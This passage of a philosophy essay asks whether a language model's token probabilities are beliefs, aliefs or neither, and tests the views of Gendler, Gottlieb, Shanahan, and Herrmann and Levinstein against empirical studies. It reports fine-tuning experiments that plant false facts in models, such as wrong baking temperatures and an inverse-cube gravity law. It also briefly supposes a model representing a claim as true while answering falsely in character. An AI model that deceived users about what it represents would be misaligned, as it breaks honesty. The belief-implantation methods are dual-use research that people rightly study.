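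The coin toss is needed because a bottle labelled "not poison" is suspicious in ordinary life, where people rarely bother to label harmless things that way. The choice of question also matters. If the researcher instead gave the model the start of a story and measured the probability of the word "died", that probability would likely be higher after "not poison" than after "safe to consume", because bottles labelled "not poison" tend to appear in more sinister stories. A perfect predictor of text would show the same difference, and so would a person who had read a lot of crime fiction and was calmly estimating what comes next.

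Token probabilities are about words, so we should expect them to be hyperopaque, changing when the words are swapped. Hyperopacity supports the alief view only where the question is about the world and the change of wording shouldn't matter to the answer. The shifts caused by rewording a question, or by moving a proposed answer into the assistant's part of the conversation, meet this condition. They are expected on the alief view, since the same proposition in different surroundings sets off different associations. Negation causes trouble in training too. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning models on documents that flag a claim as false makes them believe it.

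### The argument from arationality

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) make a more general argument in *How LLMs Might Think*. They are replying to Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who argue that language models don't think, because if they did, they would have to be rational, and they wouldn't be. They answer that bad inferences are still inferences, so something can think irrationally. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference as wrong still accepts that the pupil made one. Gottlieb and colleagues also raise the possibility of a mind that is neither rational nor irrational, because its thoughts trigger one another without any inference.

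When someone moves from "it rained last night" to "the ground is wet", the first thought supports the second. The thought of Paris can bring up the thought of France without supporting it, only because the two tend to become active together. Gottlieb and colleagues tell these cases apart by asking what it takes to break the link. They borrow an example from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum about someone who eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian dish of dried fish soaked in lye, and throws up. From then on the smell makes her feel sick, even if she learns that somebody had poisoned that particular plate.

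Two things can weaken an association like this. In *extinction*, one half of the pair keeps turning up without the other, as when a bell rings again and again with no food until the animal stops salivating. In *counterconditioning*, one half gets a new and opposite value, as when a dog with a shock collar stops trying to leave the yard. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a transition between mental states, and reasons can't, then the transition is probably associative.
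2. Only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a language model's transitions, and reasons can't.
3. So a model's transitions are probably associative.

All of this depends on models having mental states that represent the world, which Gottlieb and colleagues assume and don't try to prove. They also don't argue from network architecture. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, come closer to doing so when they cite architecture in calling language models "System 1 machines by design", meaning fast and associative. But a neural network could in principle carry out rule-governed reasoning, so its architecture doesn't settle how it reasons. Abramski and colleagues also ran an experiment that mapped how words are connected in free associations, dictionary definitions and categories. The three maps had distinct structures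 for people but were partly redundant for the models. The experiment covered only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The second premise needs the most defence, and Gottlieb and colleagues defend it by going through the ways people change a model's behaviour.

One is *continued pre-training*, which is further training on text prediction. Gottlieb and colleagues imagine a model trained only on the linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so that it always follows "sleep" with "furiously". Its developers then train it on the whole of Wikipedia, where that pairing is rare. The probability of "furiously" slowly drops until "peacefully" becomes more likely. Gottlieb and colleagues consider this a clear case of extinction, because "sleep" has repeatedly appeared without "furiously" after it.

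They classify fine-tuning with human ratings as counterconditioning. A model that has picked up "that's a stupid question" from internet forums gets low scores for saying it and stops. The low score discourages the behaviour, as the shock collar does. They use "positive or negative value" to mean only something that encourages or discourages behaviour, so they don't claim that the low score hurts.

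Sampling settings such as temperature don't fit either description. Raising the temperature may lead a model that always answered "France" to answer "France, which is in Europe", but nobody has aimed at that particular transition. Gottlieb and colleagues compare it to wiring up someone's brain so that she thinks of food whenever she does a sum. The wiring would disturb inferences and associations alike, so it can't show which she was using before. This seems right, and it fits the fact that changing the temperature doesn't change the scores.

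Gottlieb and colleagues admit that the last case, *chatting*, is the hard one. If a user points out that Baltimore isn't in Texas, a model may stop calling it the capital of Texas, which looks very much like responding to a reason. A model can also pick up a pattern from a few examples. Shown that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, it will pair 4 with 9, as if it had worked out the rule y = 2x + 1. They grant that this looks like learning and not much like association.

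Gottlieb and colleagues still deny that it is a response to reasons. Health is a reason to eat vegetables, but a child who eats them only to placate his parents isn't acting for that reason. A consideration can be someone's reason for acting only if she believes it, and they argue that this holds whether reasons are beliefs, propositions or facts. A model's beliefs, if it has any, would be stored in its parameters, which don't change during a chat. So the model can't come to believe what the user tells it, and therefore can't have that as a reason for anything.

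Perhaps that requirement is too strict, and chatting could count as rational just by steering the model's attention to what matters. They draw on the philosopher Susanna Siegel, who discusses an employer whose prejudice determines which parts of a CV he looks at. His attention can be criticized because it rests on an inference. We would therefore need to know whether a model infers before we could call its attention rational, and that was the original question.

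### Whether repetition means association

Calling training "extinction" may assume what the argument is supposed to show. Children learn their times tables and the capitals of Europe by repetition, and they end up with facts they can use. Many adults form beliefs by reading Wikipedia. Gottlieb and colleagues describe their toy model as repeatedly encountering one word without another, but the same would be true of a person reading an encyclopedia.

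Gradual change doesn't help decide the matter either. Suppose a statistician tallies how often "furiously" follows "sleep". After 100 copies of Chomsky's sentence, her estimate is 100 per cent. If the next 100 uses of "sleep" all continue differently, it falls to 50 per cent, and after 900 such uses, to 10 per cent. Her estimates decline gradually, as a fading reflex would, even though she follows the evidence at every step. The penalty in a model's first stage of training similarly pushes its probabilities to match frequencies.

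A better test is whether the change spreads. If training only weakens one pairing and strengthens another, it should have little effect on answers to questions that merely depend on the new information. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to predict the text of 40,000 invented documents, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. In Gottlieb and colleagues' terms, this is continued pre-training, or something very close to it. In one version, the documents were written as if cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The researchers then asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial kitchens and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. They ran similar tests with 24 false facts. Unless a fact was glaringly false, the models usually used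 it in tasks like these, even when it was several steps removed from the question.

A supporter of the associative view could propose a longer chain of associations, from 450 to heat, heat to wear, and wear to repair bills, and may be right. But if long chains of association can produce a sensible maintenance budget from a new oven temperature, it is hard to say what inference would add, and the conclusion that models "only" associate is less informative than it seemed.

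Some of the other results favour association. When Slocum and colleagues told a model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, it mostly stuck to the false fact. Having a reasoning model think for longer made hardly any difference. This is like the nausea that survives the news about the poison. But a well-supported belief should also survive a vague warning that something is false, and these models had seen tens of thousands of documents supporting the false fact. The most alief-like case is a model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used the false law when solving physics problems, but correctly identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

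Gottlieb and colleagues argue that a model's abilities don't show that the model as a whole makes inferences. Seeing a chair involves inference, because the brain has to work out the shape of a scene from ambiguous light, but the person's visual system makes that inference, not the person. Likewise, a model might play chess or write code using inferences made by only some part of it. This is a fair point about computation hidden inside the network, but it is less convincing for current assistants that write out their reasoning step by step, because the whole system produces those steps and then uses them.

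### New information in a conversation

The argument about chatting also has a gap, because unchanged parameters don't show that the model can't believe anything new. A person with severe amnesia can hear that Baltimore isn't in Texas, withdraw her answer for that reason, and have no memory of it ten minutes later. She has responded to a reason even though her long-term memory hasn't changed. In a model, the earlier parts of a conversation stay in the input and affect the internal activity behind every new token. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside lasting beliefs, so it isn't clear why only a lasting belief could supply a reason.

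They might say instead that chatting doesn't change a model's transitions from inputs to outputs, and that the user has only given it a different input. That is true, but it is also true of people. Someone who hears a new premise and draws a new conclusion may be reasoning just as she always has, so if this disqualifies the model, it disqualifies her too.

If chatting does change transitions, the second premise is doubtful, because Gottlieb and colleagues accept that chatting is neither extinction nor counterconditioning. The premise says that reasons *can't* change a model's transitions, and their discussion of attention doesn't establish that, because it leaves open whether the change is rational. They conclude, more cautiously, that chatting doesn't help us tell what kind of mind a model has. Training is also open to more than one interpretation, so much the same might be true of the whole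 list.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, studied what a model can take in from its prompt without further training. Slocum and colleagues had found that models would use a false fact from the prompt but often abandoned it when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger trained Alibaba's model Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of made-up facts, each document preceded by a tag stating the fact. They then put facts the model had never trained on in the tag and counted how often it acted on them as its own knowledge, without mentioning the tag. On simple questions, the original model did this 9 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

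They also used a tool that translates activity in the network's middle layers into words. When the original model processed a false fact from the tag, words like "false" and "wrong" came up often. In the trained model, they came up about as rarely as they did for true facts. The new facts held up less well under pushback than facts learned through training on documents, and Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" only to mean that a model behaves as if it believes. Still, the results make it hard to maintain that nothing belief-like can enter a model during a chat. A defender of the alief view could reply that the model was trained to go along with whatever the tag contained, which sounds like a habit.

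### Association, occurrent alief and dispositional alief

Even if every transition in a language model is associative, it doesn't follow that the 75 per cent probability on "True" is an alief. The argument from arationality is about how one mental state leads to another, whereas a token distribution is the output of that process. If somebody hears "doctor" and blurts out "nurse", association explains why they said the word, but the word itself isn't an alief.

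Calling a particular distribution an *occurrent* alief means that it is an active cluster of the kind Gendler describes, which lasts as long as the text sustains it. It may be more accurate to say that the cluster is the activity inside the network and the distribution is only its behavioural part. Either version could be true of a model that also makes inferences, just as people on the Skywalk can do mental arithmetic while they tremble.

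A separate claim is that the trained parameters hold *dispositional* aliefs. A prompt that produces an occurrent alief would normally reveal an existing disposition. But Gendler adds in a footnote to *Alief and Belief* that encountering the stimulus mustn't be what creates the disposition. Suppose we tell a model that "blick" means red in an invented language, and then ask what colour a blick car is. The model gives "red" a high probability, although nothing in training linked the two words. Under Gendler's condition, the prompt can't have activated an existing alief about blicks, because there wasn't one. A defender could appeal to a more general habit, such as repeating whatever earlier text paired with a word. But that habit isn't specific to blicks or colours, and it begins to look like a rule.

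The claim about parameters also allows for beliefs to be stored in them. Gendler suggests that beliefs may grow out of associations, and the same could happen in models if pre-training forms associations and later training turns some of them into beliefs. This would fit quite well with the view of Hofweber and colleagues that a model gets beliefs only once truth has become part of its task.

### How well the features match

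Gendler chose the word "alief" partly because many of the state's features begin with "a". Alief is associative, automatic, arational, affect-laden and action-generating, among other things. The table compares the main features of alief with what a language model has.

| Feature of alief | In a language model | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Happens automatically | The network produces a distribution for any input and can't withhold it | Good |
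| Builds up through repeated experience | Training adjusts the parameters over vast amounts of text | Good |
| Features of the surroundings set it off | The preceding text determines the scores | Good |
| Readies a response without carrying it out | The distribution makes some tokens likelier, and a separate random draw picks one | Good |
| Represents something | Philosophers disagree about whether anything in the network does | Open |
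| Includes a feeling | None is evident | Poor |
| Occurs in the brain of a conscious subject | There is no brain, and nobody has shown consciousness | Poor |

Some of the similarities between token probabilities and aliefs are weaker evidence than they seem. Calling a person's response "automatic" is informative because she can also respond deliberately. But every step a network takes is automatic, as is every step of a pocket calculator, so the word doesn't distinguish aliefs from anything else in the network.

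Token probabilities resemble aliefs more closely in their sensitivity to context. Gendler cites an experiment by the psychologist John Bargh and his colleagues in which people made sentences out of jumbled words and then went to find the experimenter, who was busy talking to someone. Most people whose words included "intrude" and "bother" interrupted within ten minutes, while almost none of those given "respect" and "patiently" did. Other laboratories have since failed to reproduce some well-known results of this type, so it isn't certain how much a few words affect what people do. A language model's next words, however, certainly depend on the tone and vocabulary of the text so far.

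The most obvious missing part is feeling, but Gendler allows for aliefs with parts missing if they are similar enough to the standard cases. A defender could also borrow Gottlieb and colleagues' idea of value, since training on ratings encourages or discourages an answer much as pleasure and disgust do. But that encouragement happened during training, whereas the visitor on the glass is frightened now. Each exception also removes one of the three parts of an alief, and with all three gone, "alief" would just be another word for association.

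Gendler's remark about a conscious subject is a harder objection to answer. If it is part of her definition, token probabilities are not aliefs unless the model is conscious, even if they fit the rest of the definition. But she may only have been saying where she expected to find aliefs. She makes the remark while explaining that she takes mental states to be physical, and she calls the whole account provisional. If that reading is right, a defender could drop the requirement and claim only that token probabilities play the same role in a model that aliefs play in people.

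Token probabilities don't quite play the role of aliefs, though, because a model has a single distribution for the next token, which already reflects everything that bears on that token. On the Skywalk, the alief is one influence among several. It pushes the visitor towards retreat, her intention to cross pushes the other way, and what she does depends on which is stronger. If association raises a model's score for "False" while something more like knowledge raises its score for "True", the 75 per cent reflects both. The alief would then be one of the influences on the scores, and nobody could read its strength off the final number.

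## The view that they are neither

If a token's final probability mixes several influences, it may be a mistake to treat it as a mental state of any kind. One reason is that the probability is a prediction about text, not a judgement about the world. Another is that a model's beliefs, if it has any, lie deeper in the network, and the probability is only an expression of them. Some philosophers also doubt that alief is a single kind of state even in people, in which case token probabilities can't be an example of it. That doubt counts only against alief, so rejecting belief as well requires one of the first two arguments.

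### Predicting what someone will say

A language model gives "Burundi" a high probability after the words "The country to the south of Rwanda is". Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, denies that this amounts to knowing where Burundi is. At most, he argues, the model knows which word is likely to come next. He compares this to completing "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little", where the only thing to know is the words of a nursery rhyme. A model will also complete a sentence about Frodo Baggins returning home with "the Shire", though this happens only in a novel. The network performs the same operation in all three cases, even though readers can tell geography, fiction and verse apart.

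Shanahan thinks that belief in the full sense requires an ability to tell truth from falsehood, which depends on having something to check words against. Someone who isn't sure about Burundi can look at a map or ask a friend, but a network that only receives text and returns probabilities can do neither. He allows that the network contains knowledge, but so does an encyclopaedia, and we don't think an encyclopaedia believes its entries.

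He leaves open whether some machine could have beliefs. He finds the word "belief" less misleading for a larger system that looks things up and corrects its answers, as many assistants now do. But he would apply it to the whole system, not to the network at its core, which produces the token probabilities. He also thinks that post-training changes little, because the network still predicts which words are likely to come next, now from among those that raters would approve of.

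A short calculation shows how far a good prediction about words can be from a judgement about facts. Many passages could have come from more than one sort of author. An ideal predictor would work out how likely each possible author is to write a given token, and weight the results by how likely each author is:

P(token) = Σₐ P(author a) × P(token | author a)

Suppose the text so far is the question whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*. There is a 0.7 chance that a careful author will answer it, who says "Yes" with probability 0.95, and a 0.3 chance that a mischievous one will, who says "Yes" with probability 0.10. The probability of "Yes" is then

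0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.665 + 0.030 = 0.695

Neither author has a credence of 0.695. Both may be certain that Fincher directed the film, since the mischievous author has to know the right answer to avoid it so reliably. A single unsure author who said "Yes" about 70 per cent of the time would produce almost the same figure.

The probabilities also change in ways that a credence about films shouldn't. Suppose the same author answers a second, unrelated question, where the right answer is again "Yes". Both authors keep to their habits and say "No" whenever they don't say "Yes".

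| Text so far | Chance that the author is careful | Probability of "Yes" next |
|---|---|---|
| First question only | 0.70 | 0.695 |
| First answer was "Yes", then second question | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| First answer was "No", then second question | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The last row is calculated from how often each author would say "No". The probability that the author is mischievous and says "No" is 0.3 × 0.90, or 0.27, and the probability that the author is careful and says "No" is 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.035. A "No" therefore makes it about 89 per cent likely that the author is mischievous. The predictor now predicts a wrong answer to the second question, although it has no new information about cinema.

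A real network needn't contain anything like a list of authors. Post-training also weakens the objection, because it makes one kind of author, the helpful assistant, much more likely than the others. If the careful author's share rises to 0.98, the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.93, close to that author's own rate. But this is still the rate at which a certain character would say "Yes", and someone who is completely sure could say "Yes" only 95 per cent of the time. Hofweber and colleagues could accept all of this for a model that has had only the first stage of training, since they already deny that such a model has beliefs.

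The calculation still involves something like beliefs, though. The 0.7 looks a lot like a credence about who is writing, rather than about who made the film. And an author who is nearly always right is hard to predict without some grasp of the right answers.

### Whether a predictor can also track the truth

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann build a reply to Shanahan on this last point. They think he infers how a system works from what it is for. An investor may care only about her returns, but she still has beliefs about companies, because those beliefs are how she gets her returns. In the same way, a network that only predicts tokens might keep track of what is true because that improves its predictions. Evolution also selected our ancestors for reproducing, and we still manage to find out the truth about some things.

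Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the mistaken inference the "redescription fallacy". They think it ignores post-training, which gives models other aims, and confuses the task that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, add that the argument would count against human minds too. They also cite evidence from inside networks. For example, the internal activity of a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello revealed which squares were black, white or empty.

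This is a good answer to the claim that a predictor *can't* be sensitive to truth, but it doesn't show that any particular model is. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that in some environments accurate beliefs bring little advantage, and that in others a creature may do better without forming beliefs. Text seems to be a mixed environment. A model can finish a nursery rhyme without knowing the truth about stars, but it would be hard to continue a long calculation convincingly without getting the sums right. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the question is largely empirical, and admit that they haven't fully answered the worry that a network's internal states aren't *about* the world, and so can't be true or false.

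The reply also does little to show that the token probabilities are themselves beliefs. An investor's order to buy 100 shares depends on her beliefs, but the order isn't a belief. She might buy shares in a company she considers badly run because she expects other people to want them next week. Similarly, if a model tracks the truth in order to predict text, its beliefs are among the inputs to the prediction, and the probabilities are the output.

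### Looking for beliefs inside the network

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), set out what an internal state would have to be like to count as a belief. They recommend looking inside the network partly because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on models. An experimenter can pay people for good forecasts. If someone reports a credence of x in a claim, she gets 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. A person whose real credence is 0.75 earns about 81 cents on average if she reports it, but only 75 cents if she pretends to be certain. A model can't receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would care about it. But researchers can inspect and alter everything in a network, which they can't do with a brain.

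They hope to find a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or as true to some degree, and that the model uses to determine what to write. They propose four criteria for recognising one: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion more or less fully. They wrote the criteria for internal states, but applying them to token probabilities helps show what those probabilities lack.

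*Accuracy* means being mostly right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein liken this to interpreting speakers of an unknown language, whom we can reasonably assume to be right about whether it's raining but not about monetary policy. In the better models, the probability of "Yes" meets this standard quite well. But a test of settled questions can't separate truth from things that usually go with it, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. A model that only predicted what a well-read person would say might get the same score.

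For *coherence*, the representation should be available for logical combinations of sentences and give consistent results. If a model's credence that Paris is in France is 0.9 and its credence that Proust was French is 0.8, then its credence that both are true has to be between 0.7 and 0.8, whichever claim comes first. Token probabilities are available for any combination, because anyone can ask a yes-or-no question about it. They do much worse on consistency, as the tests with negated claims and reworded questions showed.

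Even perfect consistency would prove less than one might expect. Levinstein and Herrmann give the following example, in which x is a claim and B is the statement that people commonly believe it:

P(x and B) + P(not x or not B) = 1

This holds for every claim, so a measurement could respond to "true and commonly believed" instead of "true" and its results would still add up to 1, as they should. Even if Li and colleagues had found perfect coherence in the model they tested, that wouldn't have shown that the probabilities were about truth.

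*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading the representation works on every subject. This matters because people most want to know what a model believes where nobody has checked the answer. Token probabilities meet this condition easily, since "Yes" expresses agreement whether the question is about cities or numbers. They may meet it too easily, because "Yes" is also the likely answer to whether Frodo returned to the Shire. A person would rightly say yes too, but a high probability of "Yes" therefore needs some interpretation before it can count as a belief about the real world.

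Token probabilities fail the criterion of *use*, which requires the model to rely on a representation, together with other information, in working out what to produce. The distribution is the network's output, and once the program has drawn a token, only that token goes back into the text. If lowering the temperature raises the probability of "True" from 75 to 90 per cent, but the program draws "True" in either case, the network's next set of scores will be the same. Later steps can use the internal activity that led to the 75 per cent, but they don't have access to the 75 per cent itself.

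This makes the internal activity a better candidate for belief than the distribution. It would also explain why the same belief could go with very different probabilities. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that true beliefs would help both a model that aimed to tell the truth and one that aimed to deceive, though the two would behave quite differently. A network predicting the mischievous author might represent the claim about Fincher as true and, for that reason, give "Yes" a probability of 0.10.

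Philosophers who think of belief as a pattern of dispositions won't accept use as a requirement, because on their view the model doesn't need an inner representation to consult. A person who would say "yes" if asked doesn't normally consult her own tendency to say it. Herrmann and Levinstein agree that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations. They defend their criteria as practical ones, suited to systems whose internals we can inspect and whose behaviour provides little evidence. The point about behaviour is weaker now that models carry out long tasks with software tools, because there is much more behaviour to observe.

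According to Millière and Buckner, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that chatbots plainly answer questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. This is a serious alternative to searching for representations inside the model, but it doesn't support treating token probabilities as beliefs. It credits beliefs to the chatbot, which does the answering, because of how it behaves over whole exchanges. A single distribution is at most a small part of that evidence.

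Perhaps nothing inside a network meets the four criteria. Existing probes have had trouble even with the word "not". Herrmann and Levinstein say that if no representation qualifies, it probably won't be useful to describe models as having beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident that models represent the world, but they think that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those inconclusive. So the claim that a model's beliefs lie inside the network still depends partly on what future research finds. The claim that the distribution isn't a belief doesn't depend on those findings, provided that a model must use something for it to count as a belief.

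### Whether alief is a single kind of state

Gendler left open whether the content of an alief can be a proposition. Mandelbaum (2013), in *Against Alief*, argues that her account has a problem either way.

If an alief's content can be a proposition, aliefs look very much like beliefs, which also come with feelings and a readiness to act. Someone who believes there is a tiger in her bed is frightened and prepared to run. Even thinking of a penguin makes people quicker to say "penguin" and to recognise the word. Mandelbaum also cites some early evidence that every concept carries a faint positive or negative feeling, which might help people choose a coffee mug without weighing up the options. If he is right, no feature on Gendler's list sets aliefs apart from beliefs.

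Suppose an alief contains only associated ideas, such as cyanide, danger and avoidance, with nothing to join them into a thought. It is then hard to see why Rozin's participants avoided the bottle with the cyanide label and not, as Mandelbaum puts it, the window or the experimenter's forehead. Their reluctance was about that bottle, which suggests something more like the thought "that is cyanide". Mandelbaum adds that these states seem to take part in inferences. Fans will pay a lot for clothes a celebrity has worn, but far less if someone has washed them since, as though washing removed something the celebrity had left behind. Few people would say they believed in such a residue, yet they react to the washing much as they would if they did.

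The laundry example is less clear than it looks, because the murderer's sweater in Rozin and colleagues' survey had also just been washed, and few students were indifferent to wearing it. A defender of alief could say that inference explains why washing lowers the price, and that alief explains the reaction that remains after washing.

Mandelbaum suggests a better reply for Gendler: define alief by what changes it rather than by its content. A state with a proposition as its content could still differ from belief if evidence hardly affected it. He would want a clear case in which new evidence changed someone's belief but not their alief. He warns that beliefs can also resist evidence, as when some members of doomsday cults became more confident after the world failed to end.

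The penguin example is the biggest problem for reading token probabilities as aliefs. A raised probability for a word is a lot like a readied response, and this seemed to be one of the better matches between token probabilities and aliefs. But if every belief and concept readies words, the match doesn't favour alief over belief. The bottle argument is also a problem for this reading. If a story puts poison in the left-hand bottle and sugar in the right, a competent model should predict that a character will fall ill only after drinking from the left one. A version with the contents swapped can use exactly the same words. If the model's probabilities differ between the two versions, they depend on how the words fit together, which a simple list of associated ideas can't explain.

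Gregory Currie and Anna Ichino object that Gendler's examples don't belong together. They think different combinations of familiar states, such as belief, desire, imagination and perception, can explain most of them. A few examples may require representations that belong to part of a person's mind rather than to the whole person, but none requires alief as Gendler officially describes it. Currie and Ichino also reject her argument from hyperopacity. The best reply is probably that a single explanation for the Skywalk, the missing wallet and the cyanide label would be worth having, and that the "not sodium cyanide" experiment makes imagination an awkward explanation in at least one case. But giving several things one name doesn't explain them, so the reply depends on finding something the cases share.

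Their approach carries over to token probabilities fairly naturally. A high probability for "Paris" may depend on stored information about France, one for "Shire" on a story, and one for "red" on a made-up word that the user has just defined. All three are numbers attached to tokens, but this shared format doesn't show that they were produced in the same way. It would be surprising if one psychological term suited every case. And if Currie and Ichino are right about hyperopacity, sensitivity to wording isn't unique to alief, so finding it in a model would be weak evidence of alief.

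Nagel questions Gendler's view that beliefs keep up with reality better than aliefs do. Besides the gambling experiment, she describes cases in which the wish to be consistent distorts judgement. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people spend an hour on tedious tasks and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it had been fun. Those paid $1 later rated the tasks more highly than those paid $20, apparently because they had no other way to justify what they had said. In a later experiment of this type, low payment changed people's stated attitudes but not their automatic ones.

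Nagel also discusses fear of spiders, which seems an ideal case for alief because people with the phobia agree that it is irrational. But on several tests of automatic association, they scored no differently from people without it. The researchers concluded that everyone had the negative association, and that people with the phobia couldn't override it or didn't try. As Nagel says, Gendler could reply that we all have the same alief about spiders and that some of us manage to act on our beliefs instead. That reply seems reasonable, but it means that knowing someone's aliefs isn't enough to predict what she will do. We would also need to know when she will act on her beliefs instead, which Gendler's theory does little to explain.

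A low token probability may likewise be a poor guide to the strength of an association. Suppose a model picks up a prejudiced association in pretraining, and post-training teaches it not to voice the prejudice. The offensive word now has a very low probability, but the association could be as strong as before, suppressed by something else in the network. The participants who got a dollar are a reason to be cautious about treating consistency as a sign of belief. A model's later answers may agree with its earlier ones only because the earlier ones are in the text it is continuing.

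These critics all accept that people tremble on the Skywalk. If the critics are right, "alief" might still be a handy label for such reactions, but calling token probabilities aliefs would mean little more than calling them automatic and dependent on association.

### In-between belief and quasi-belief

Perhaps there isn't always a definite answer to whether someone believes something. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks of a belief as a cluster of dispositions, such as being ready to assert the claim, to act on it, to draw conclusions from it and to feel surprised if it turns out false. When a person has some of these and lacks others, he thinks it isn't quite right to say either that she believes the claim or that she doesn't, and he calls this *in-between believing*. On this view, we could describe the visitor on the Skywalk by listing how she is disposed to speak, feel and move,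 without adding a second state called alief. A model that asserts a fact, uses it when writing software and abandons it when a user objects might be another mixed case, though Schwitzgebel counts conscious experiences among the dispositions, so a model may never have the full set. In-between believing is different from having a middling credence, because the probability of "Yes" reflects only one disposition, and a model could give it 0.99 while lacking most of the others.

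In 2025, David Chalmers proposed a term that avoids the question of whether models really have minds. A system has a *quasi-belief* if its behaviour can be interpreted as the behaviour of something with that belief. People who think belief requires nothing more can drop the "quasi", which is there for those who think belief also requires consciousness. Millière and Buckner describe a related proposal of his, to look inside models for "generalized propositional attitudes", which would be like beliefs and desires but without the features peculiar to human ones. If a model names Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, corrects a user who names someone else and includes the film in a list of his work, it has a quasi-belief that he directed it. One token distribution can't establish this, because the interpretation has to make sense of the model's behaviour as a whole. When the model is playing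 a mischievous character, the best interpretation might be that it has this quasi-belief even though it gives "Yes" a probability of only 0.10.

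## Whether token probabilities follow evidence or association

Beliefs are supposed to change with evidence and aliefs with habituation, so observing what changes a model's probabilities should help us decide whether to read them as beliefs or aliefs. But people's beliefs often resist evidence, so it isn't obvious how responsive a model's probabilities must be to count as beliefs.

### How much a belief has to respond to evidence

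Suppose someone thinks that Missoula is the capital of Montana, then changes her mind when a friend from Montana tells her it is Helena. Cases like this lead many philosophers to think that people are strongly inclined to adjust their beliefs to the evidence. Grace Helton's *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* defends a weaker requirement, partly because psychologists have found that people tend to hang on to what they already believe. On Helton's view, a state counts as a belief only if the person is able, with her current mental mechanisms and skills, to weaken, suspend or drop it in response to strong contrary evidence.

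Helton argues that people with strong evidence against a belief are rationally obliged to revise it, and that nobody can have an obligation of this kind without being able to meet it. So people must be able to revise their beliefs. A stubborn man who could change his mind but hasn't still has a belief, but Helton accepts that a delusion no evidence could shift is not one, even if the patient sincerely asserts it, acts on it and draws conclusions from it. Philosophers who count delusions as beliefs, such as Lisa Bortolotti, would have to show that patients can revise them, or reject Helton's view.

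Marley-Payne asks for even less. One of his examples is a teenager who would change his mind about the job market if his friends told him it was tough, but not if his family did. He concludes that a belief needs to respond only to *some* evidence. That may be right about people, but the gambling experiment suggested that gut reactions respond to some evidence too, so a requirement this weak can't separate belief from alief.

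Helton's version of the requirement is more useful for models because it is about present mechanisms and skills. Further training changes the network itself, which seems closer to giving a person a new skill than to giving her new evidence. In that case, a finished model meets the requirement only if its probabilities can respond to evidence in the prompt.

### A test with an imperfect source

Take a claim to which a model gives a probability of 0.5, and add a source that is right 80 per cent of the time. If the source affirms the claim, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating credences, gives

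P(claim | source affirms it) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If the source denies the claim, the 0.8 and the 0.2 swap, and the result is 0.2. Association, at least in its simplest form, predicts that the probability will rise in both cases, because both messages mention the claim and so make it more active.

Text prediction is harder to tell apart from belief, since a sensible author would also say "Yes" more often after an affirmation and less often after a denial. A prompt can separate the two by changing who seems to be writing without changing the evidence, as with the careful and mischievous authors. For instance, it might include a string of wrong answers on unrelated subjects.

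| What the prompt contains | Belief | Association | Text prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source that is right 80% of the time affirms the claim | 0.8 | Above 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The same source denies the claim | 0.2 | Above 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A source that is right half the time affirms the claim | 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The 80% source affirms the claim, after wrong answers on other subjects | 0.8 | Above 0.5 | Down towards 0.2 |

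The 0.2 in the bottom row assumes a writer who says the opposite of what a sensible author would say.

In real prompts, a denial contains words like "not" and "false", which are themselves associated with "No", so a richer associative account could predict a fall in probability. Someone with firm beliefs can also still play a character, so if the probabilities change with the supposed author, that is evidence against belief only when the model is meant to be answering for itself.

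Another problem is that many researchers count written answers and never measure the probability of an answer token. If a model answers immediately at a temperature of 1, an answer's frequency over many trials should match its probability. But if the model reasons first, each answer follows different reasoning, so the count describes the whole process rather than any single distribution.

### Sources that affirm and sources that deny

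In 2020 Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze reported that language models of the time handled negation badly, hardly distinguishing "Birds can" from "Birds cannot" when they filled in the next word. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports a similar pattern in how later models respond to evidence. Supporting evidence raised confidence in an answer in every model and by every measure. Conflicting evidence lowered both confidence and accuracy only in GPT-4o, and only when the researchers asked it to state its confidence. Simple association would produce roughly this pattern, with confidence rising after supporting evidence but not falling correspondingly after conflicting evidence.

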